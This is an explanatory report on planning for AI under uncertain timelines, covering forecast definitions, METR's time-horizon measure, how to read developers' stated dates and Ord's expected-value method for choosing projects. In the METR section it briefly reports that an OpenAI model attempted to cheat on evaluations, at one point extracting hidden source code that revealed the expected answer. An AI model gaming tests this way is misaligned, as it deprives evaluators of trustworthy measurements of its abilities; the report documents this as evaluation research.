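# How organisations should plan when AI timelines are uncertain

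## What it means to plan for AI when the dates are unknown

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect. Forecasters disagree about these dates by decades. Meanwhile, governments, companies, AI developers and charitable funders have to train staff, sign contracts, write laws and pay for research that takes years to produce results. Planning under uncertain timelines means making these commitments sensibly without first deciding which forecast is right.

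A hospital group's board might, for example, meet in December 2026 to approve a five-year plan for its workforce and computer systems. The plan would fix how many radiographers and medical secretaries the group trains and tie it to one supplier of patient-records software until the end of 2031. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes him in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay on planning with uncertain dates. If Amodei is right, the plan may be out of date about a year after the vote. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for something similar, long after the plan ends. The board cannot wait for forecasters to agree, because failing to fund training places now will leave posts empty later.

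### What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many fields. Some forecasters require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work the RAND report describes, compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

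The choice of definition now matters in practice, because a board that had written "when AGI arrives" into its plan would be arguing about whether it already had. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on the company's GPT-6 Astra model as the point at which AGI was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark on which Astra scored 99.9%, do not accept that score as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world. Astra's score also fell to 62.7% when the organisers ran it with neutral software instead of a setup that rival developers cannot use.

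Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the world on a civilisational scale. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives examples such as AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He prefers this threshold because events are likely to disrupt any plan that would produce results only after it is reached.

Changing how the target is defined can move an AI forecast by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about two differently worded targets. The median answer gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For full automation of labour, the median was 2116, 69 years later. A similar survey one year before had produced medians of 2060 and 2164, so the two dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier in the space of a year.

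Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But they also list the 69-year gap between the two medians among the framing effects that are a problem for expert surveys, meaning that people answer differently when the wording changes. It would therefore be a mistake to read the gap as an estimate of how long deployment takes. Their report describes the earlier target as "every task" in one place and "most human professions" in another, and the 2047 figure goes with "every task". (Language models drafted most of the report's prose, under the authors' direction and checking.) Planners can learn very little from a date without knowing how its target is defined.

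### From a working system to a changed society

Sorting the forecasts by stage clears up part of the confusion. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Technical capability comes when the first system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when organisations have built that ability into widely used products and ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

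Each stage can trail the one before it by years. A developer may hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a similar case from 2026, in which Anthropic had finished training models between July and October and was using them for its own research, but had not released them. Once a system is released, customers need time to put it to use. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

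That precedent may be a poor guide to AI. Factories had to install electric motors, whereas a software company can offer a new model to the whole world in a day, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI system might shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment. They still use the three stages to identify what a forecaster is predicting, but they warn against assuming that the delays will be as long as they were in the past. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

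Different parts of the hospital plan depend on different stages. Attackers can do damage with a dangerous capability long before ordinary businesses have adopted it, so the group's computer security has to keep pace with what AI can do. Staffing depends more on which AI tools hospitals have adopted, so the board will usually have longer to watch and adjust.

### Known risks and deep uncertainty

A hospital with records of many past winters can estimate how many beds seasonal influenza will fill and weigh the cost of spare beds against the chance of needing them. This is planning under risk, where the probabilities are known. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them.

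AI timelines fit the second description well. Forecasters have no record of past AGI arrivals to check their methods against. They disagree about whether present techniques can lead to AGI, how quickly the results would spread, and how much AI would speed up further AI research. The disagreement persists even when everyone uses the same definition. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

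Researchers disagree about whether planners should still write down probabilities. In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that they should, and that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to spread one's own probabilities over a wide range of years. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) leave their scenarios without probabilities because they want measures that hold up across many futures and doubt that anyone can rank those futures reliably. The dispute matters less than it first appears, because Mengesha and Collins's method lets a government add probabilities if it has them, and neither approach permits a plan built around a single year.

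Governments usually follow a method that Mengesha and colleagues call "predict-then-act", ranking threats by likelihood and impact and then preparing for those with the highest expected harm. In their main example, an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations had not anticipated a disease that, like COVID-19, spreads through people without symptoms. This shows that a country can name roughly the right threat and still prepare for the wrong version of it, though one failure does not prove that another method would have done better. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment has another limitation for AI planning, because it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

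The alternative is to "monitor and adapt". Planners consider many possible futures and pay now for measures that help in most of them, along with cheap protection against the worst. They also agree beforehand on which observable signs will lead them to revisit the plan. American defence planners, financial supervisors and Dutch flood engineers already work this way. The weak point is that people may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether AI has crossed it, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that such disputes can block action.

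Organisations should monitor AI progress without waiting for proof before they act. Every measure has a lead time between its start and its effect, so a sign that appears in 2029 is too late for a training programme that needed to begin in 2027. Ord compares an official who picks whichever credible forecast suits him to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it will not. He doubts that the uncertainty about AI will clear before the events happen, and by then only the bluntest responses will be left.

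Some of the board's choices do not depend on the dispute about dates. Preparation for present capabilities deals with AI systems that people can already use. In a hospital, it would include rules for staff who draft patient letters with a chatbot, and defences against intruders who use AI. Preparation for rapid progress consists of measures that are useful mainly if much more capable systems arrive soon, such as a right to leave the records contract early. Rapid progress is plausible. The Indian Express reports an estimate that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

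Two further terms describe what the work changes, regardless of its timing. Technical safety research aims to make AI systems themselves behave as intended and resist misuse. Societal adaptation means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread, for instance by making sure a hospital can still treat patients after a cyberattack.

### METR's time horizon

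The best-known measure for monitoring AI is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

To calculate the figure, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always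 succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon does not mean that AI can do any two hours of a professional's work. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor with no prior knowledge of the project. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with self-contained instructions and results that a computer can check.

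*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of the best systems at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the horizon slightly more than triples each year. Progress has since been faster, and the tasks are now too easy to measure the best systems reliably. Once an agent can do nearly all of them, its score depends on the few long tasks that remain and on statistical modelling choices. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. On 8 May, when it added a measurement for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

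METR (2026) said that the result of its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected such attempts at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The 16-hour warning applied to the older tasks. The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. The headline result is also second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a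 Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate held for a year, task length would increase about tenfold.

Planners should treat "about a working week" as an order of magnitude, because the length of the time horizon is less well established than how fast it doubles. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through to the final figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour week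 into a range from about 17 to 92 hours. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time too.

Models do worse on less tidy work. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its own agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These tasks differ from METR's, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, but OpenAI's figures are still far from showing that agents can complete week-long tasks half the time.

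## How to read an AI developer's stated timeline

By the time a developer's forecast reaches a hospital board, it has usually shrunk to a year in a headline. The board can recover most of what it needs by going back to the original statement and asking five questions:

1. What event does the speaker predict?
2. Is the year an earliest date, a most likely date or a median?
3. What probability does the speaker attach to it?
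4. What has to stay true for the date to hold?
5. What does the speaker know privately, and what does the speaker stand to gain?

An earliest date is the first year in which the event could plausibly happen. The most likely date is the year with the highest probability. The median is the year by which the speaker thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures, gives 2028 as his most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he sees only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030. Ord, who gives these figures in his essay for Forethought, says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

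### Amodei's dates

In January 2025, Amodei forecast 2026 or 2027 as the most likely date. In February he wrote that AI would "possibly" resemble a new country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly" by 2030. He didn't specify a test in either statement, so people could still be arguing in 2028 about whether he was right. He also described only what AI would be able to do, and didn't say when hospitals would be using it.

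Within a month, Amodei changed his wording from "most likely" to "possibly". A most likely date can have less than a 50% chance of being right, and "possibly" commits him to almost nothing. His strong claim is that 2030 is "almost certainly" the latest date. He gave no number, but on any ordinary reading the phrase leaves very little room for a later one. By contrast, Kokotajlo, a leading figure among people who expect AI soon, puts close to half his probability on dates after 2030.

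By June 2026, Amodei had spelled out a condition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that his "country of geniuses" was likely if AI's scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer" (Amodei, 2026). Scaling laws are the observed pattern that AI systems become more capable as developers train them with more computing power. Counting from June 2026, his window runs from mid-2027 to mid-2028. It ends about six months later than the window in his first statement, which he made 17 months earlier.

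In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a mainly academic body, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to reach AGI, according to the consultancy BCG. They answered before the models of 2026 existed, and developers change their methods as well as adding computing power. The survey gives more reason to doubt Amodei's "almost certainly" than his dates.

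Even if the condition holds, customers may have to wait. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of the risk of cyberattacks. It later reversed the order, but BCG lists government control of access as one reason AGI could exist without becoming widely available. A hospital outside the United States should not assume it can buy a product on the date a developer gives for the capability.

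### Goals, extrapolations and warnings

OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a goal. The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance research on deep learning and on alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend). When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the date in October 2025, he said the company might fail completely. A company can sensibly set a target it expects to miss half the time, because a deadline attracts staff and money and keeps teams working on the same thing. Planners can use the date to learn what OpenAI is trying to build, but they need another source to estimate how likely it is to succeed by then.

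In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic extrapolated from the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If the trend continues, the company wrote, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. This prediction is much easier to check than one about a country of geniuses. It also requires only two doublings from November 2026, when press reports put the task length at about one working week. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length would reach four weeks around the end of June 2027. On METR's measure, AI would still succeed at tasks of that length only half the time.

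Several statements from the last three months of 2026 give estimates of how soon superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, could arrive. In October Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said at a conference in India that it could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He also called AI's abilities "spiky", because it is superhuman at mathematics but has lapses of common sense. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for Defense One on 19 November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not appear within a year if trends continued and developers did not slow down.

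Phrases such as "could be" and "as soon as" indicate the early end of a range of possible dates. A planner who records "as soon as 2027" as "expected in 2027" is treating the earliest date as the developer's forecast.

### What Anthropic knew about its own speed

Developers know things that outsiders don't, and the most important may be how much AI is speeding up their own research. If AI helps to build better AI, each improvement can speed up the next, which makes the nearer dates more plausible.

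In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, it said that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate the work.

The two figures are compatible, because the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest went on at the old pace, the whole would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, since the work Claude leads also takes time, or larger, since AI helps staff with everything else. Sarma and colleagues add that developers may need to automate more research just to keep progress at its present rate.

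METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

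The benchmark estimate behind that conclusion is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier results understated the rate, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

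METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the newest internal model made them as much as 12 times faster, but METR gave those answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because a faster individual does not speed up the whole company as much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's cautions, that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

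Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision but accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check.

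METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August statement. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

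Here the developer's public wording made progress sound slower, so AI companies don't always exaggerate. One possible reason is that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which gives the company some reason to prefer a number that doesn't cross it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

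Developers also have other reasons to state near dates. Investors will pay more for a company they believe is close to building transformative AI. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, two weeks after METR published, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* had said the sale could be the largest of its kind ever. OpenAI's listing is likely to follow in 2027, according to Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei is also campaigning for AI legislation, and a near date makes the case for it more urgent. Zvi's *AI #197* describes his most recent effort, a second essay on pacing the technology. None of these motives shows that a date is wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence that the speaker did not choose.

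### Claims that have fallen due

Few developer forecasts have passed their deadlines, but Amodei's forecast about code has. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

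That report came from one of the heaviest users of AI, and the share it claimed for eight months after the later 90% deadline was still only "over 80%". If Amodei meant code everywhere, he probably missed by more. His prediction didn't come true on time, but it was much closer than any prediction that the share would stay small.

Amodei's forecast would have misled a workforce planner even if it had come true on time. BCG points out that software engineers have moved to the parts of the job that AI cannot do, such as judging how a whole system should fit together, and that their employment continues to rise. A company that had stopped training programmers in March 2025 because of the forecast would now be short of them.

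OpenAI's record is harder to judge. Its goal for September 2026 was an automated "research intern", and that month it said it had met the goal by its own measurements. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI describes the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. Yet the company's own figures for October show its agents completing only 35% of tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Human direction might make up the difference, so both claims could be true. But OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and judged the result. It would have missed the goal under a standard that required the intern to finish most day-long tasks.

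AI Futures also graded its own predictions, less generously. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. The group later found that real progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure it then revised to "more like 75%". At 65%, an event that the scenario places in April 2027 would happen in May 2028. At 75%, it would happen in December 2027. Both dates assume that the pace stays constant.

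Many readers took 2027 to be the group's central forecast. Kokotajlo said his timelines were already longer than that when the scenario came out, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In December 2025 the group published a new model that forecast superintelligence in 2034, while Kokotajlo's own estimate was around 2030.

Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that METR's twofold speed-up has since put Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) This is consistent with the 65% grade, which covers the scenario's predictions for 2025, whereas Zvi is comparing the speed of research at one company in late 2026. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year,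 so independent forecasters have underestimated progress as well as overestimated it.

### Independent forecasts compared

Four well-known sources of independent forecasts cover different events. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Metaculus is a website where volunteers submit and update probabilities. AI Futures publishes estimates by Kokotajlo and his colleagues. AI Impacts is the research group that ran the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

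| Forecast | Event | Median date | Conditions and cautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a set of tests | August 2028 | About 1,800 volunteers |
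| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system: harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 | About 1,900 volunteers |
| AI Futures (Kokotajlo), 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | One person's estimate, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | The oldest forecast here; assumes no major disruption to science |

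Different definitions explain some of the spread. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, even though both are from the same month, because one set of tests is harder. But definitions cannot account for the 20-year gap between Kokotajlo and the institute's experts, which reflects a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Kokotajlo's definition requires AI to match top experts, which is at least as demanding as beating nine professionals in ten, yet he expects it much sooner.

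The institute's dates also look earlier than they should when compared with the others. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, so it doesn't reach 50% until after 2050. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A board should look for the row in the table whose event is closest to the one in the developer's statement. It should not average the rows, because their dates refer to different events and the oldest estimate was made in 2023. For Amodei's "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", the closest row is probably Kokotajlo's or the institute's, whose medians range from 2030 to 2050.

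### Evidence that is sturdier than a year

Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that people use to judge AI timelines. They give their highest rating to growth in the computing power available for training, capital investment, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, and a low rating to forecasts of specific years and of AI's economic effects.

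The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, so even a highly rated signal may not predict when AGI will arrive. More computing power is necessary for progress but may not be enough, and investors can inflate a bubble. Specific years rank low because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting. An older analysis of 95 AI predictions found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed.

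Investment may deserve a lower rating as evidence than it gets. Investors put money into AI partly because developers say that powerful systems are close, so commentators who then cite the investment as evidence for that claim are counting the same opinion twice. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and so may err in the same direction.

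Forecasts also change what they predict. An optimistic date attracts money and talent, which may bring the event forward, and a pessimistic one can delay it by reducing investment. The best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. The semiconductor industry based its planning on it, and companies worked to keep to that rate because they expected their rivals to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". OpenAI's March 2028 goal could have a similar effect if competitors treat it as the date to beat.

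Hospitals could produce the same effect on a small scale. If the group announced that AI would replace its medical secretaries by 2028, people might stop applying for the posts, and the hospitals would be short of secretaries whether or not the software worked.

### What a leader may infer from a developer's date

A developer's date is good evidence of what the company is trying to build and when its leaders think they might succeed. Those leaders have seen models that the public has not. When several of them name dates within the next two or three years, a board can no longer dismiss early arrival as far-fetched and should ask what would go wrong in its hospitals if those dates were right.

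The board should infer that the event will probably have happened by the named year only if the speaker has said so. The date also doesn't show when the hospital will be able to buy the system, or how many secretaries it will need afterwards. If the year passes without the event, the board should not conclude that the danger has gone. For example, Amodei's forecast about code missed its deadline, but during that period AI went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

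In the papers for the December meeting, "AGI by 2027" might become: "In June 2026 the head of Anthropic said that AI with the abilities of a country of geniuses was likely by about mid-2028 if current trends continued. He gave no percentage. His company has since sold shares to the public. Independent median dates for comparable AI range from 2030 to 2050." The longer wording lets a board member see which parts to question.

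## Choosing projects when the date could be near or distant

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that planners should choose projects with the whole range of dates in mind, rather than having either "short timelines" (a belief that AI will arrive soon) or long ones. The hospital board, for example, faces medians that run from 2030 to 2050. If it planned for a year in the middle, such as 2040, its hospitals would be unprepared if AI arrived in 2029, and would have wasted the extra time if it arrived in 2060.

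### Ord's case for a wide range

Experts still disagree about the date, though many on both sides have moved their forecasts earlier. Anyone confident of a narrow range must believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. But Ord points out that when two equals disagree, the other person is the better judge about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

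Many of the experts have wide distributions themselves. Kokotajlo gives a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and has a median of 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. In 2023 he and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Since then, Kokotajlo's estimate has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier.

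Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI could reach Kokotajlo's threshold, matching top human experts, some years before it doubled the rate of progress, so the eight years between the two medians may overstate their disagreement.

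Disagreement among experts is a good reason for a wide distribution, but it doesn't determine its shape. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, whereas Kokotajlo gives his version at least 50% in roughly the same period. Disagreement is also a stronger reason for a hospital board, which cannot assess the technical evidence, than for someone who has studied it. One reader who had talked to many other forecasters replied to Ord online that deferring to them made his distribution only a bit wider.

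A wide distribution over AGI dates protects a planner from following the latest shift in opinion. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video about why many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before. Opinion was already swinging back by the time he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Ord's view changed less, and in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin he still thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

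### A project's value across all the dates

Once planners have a distribution, they can compare projects with a short formula:

Expected value = Σ P(t) × V(t)

Here P(t) is the probability that AI arrives in period t, V(t) is what the project is worth if it does, and Σ means adding up the results for every period. The probabilities are the same for every project, but each project has its own values, which planners usually have to guess.

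Suppose a charitable foundation must choose between training security staff for hospitals, which would take until January 2029, and setting up a research institute that would produce its first useful results in January 2033. Assume that each project is worth 1 if it finishes before AI arrives and 0 otherwise. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, which gives the probabilities below.

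| AI arrives | Probability | Value of training, finished by January 2029 | Value of institute, finished by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 1 | 0 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 1 | 1 |
| Later | 24% | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 0.72 | 0.37 |

The training keeps 72% of its value and the institute keeps 37%, so the foundation should prefer the institute only if its results, delivered in time, would be worth more than about 1.9 times as much as the training. A project finishing in January 2037 would keep 24% and would have to be worth three times as much as the training.

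If the foundation planned only for the most likely period, January 2029 to January 2033, it would reject the institute however valuable the institute's results might be, because the project is worth nothing if the date falls in that period. Under the formula, the foundation could still choose the institute, because Kokotajlo gives a 37% probability to later dates.

Slow projects lose much less value on Ord's own distribution. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. His distribution gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its value. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord believed there was no time to write another, and he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. On Kokotajlo's dates, a five-year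 book would keep between 37% and 50% of its value. To be worth writing, it would have to be at least twice as valuable as something the author could finish tomorrow, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's dates.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. He offers no data for this, but the arithmetic works if the advantage is that large.

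The worked example undervalues slow projects because it treats unfinished work as worthless, which it rarely is. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand incomplete alignment research to capable AI systems, which might then finish it. Without that groundwork, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. If both of the foundation's projects kept 30% of their value when AI overtook them, their expected values would rise to about 0.80 and 0.56, and the institute would need to be only 1.4 times as valuable.

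Planners also have to choose which event to plan around. Readers who replied to Ord objected that his examples of transformative AI, such as mass unemployability and a doubling of technological progress, might happen years apart. He agreed, but said he knew of no sharper definition that would tell people when their work on AI had to be finished. An organisation with a particular project in mind can define the event more sharply by asking what would make that project useless. For a radiography school, that would be hospitals needing far fewer radiographers.

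### How much one more project adds

So far the example covers only whether a project finishes in time. V(t) also depends on how much difference the project makes if it does, which can vary a lot with the date.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) makes the formal argument for giving early arrival extra weight. It compares safety work for roughly human-level AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Cotton-Barratt reasoned that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. One more researcher therefore adds ten times as much to a field of ten people as to a field of 100. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on its safety, so each person's contribution matters more.

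Cotton-Barratt compared the value of work aimed at early and late arrival by multiplying three ratios. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how likely early arrival was compared with late arrival, how relevant today's work would be in each case, and how much more work the later problem would eventually receive. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By this estimate, work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable, even though they considered early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

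This result assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much work others do later. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, by contrast, a field grows exponentially, and a 1% boost today leaves it 1% larger from then on. The value of extra work then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, not on the field's eventual size. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

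Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions, so the truth probably lies between them. The inputs are very uncertain. Combining his colleagues' lowest answers in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.1, and combining their highest gives 153. The inputs are also 11 years old. The early period ended in 2035, and forecasters now give far more probability to dates before then, but many more people work on AI safety, which probably makes early arrival less neglected. The 3.3 is therefore too uncertain and dated to reuse, but Cotton-Barratt's broader conclusion is more reliable. Neither case is worth thousands of times more than the other, so an excellent project for one will often beat an ordinary project for the other.

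The main advantage of long projects is that they have time to grow. Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later, it has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it has done thousands of times as much good as he would have done alone. He also describes meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. Hundreds of people now work in it. But Ord chose these examples knowing how they turned out, whereas a funder considering a new organisation has to allow for the chance that it will never grow.

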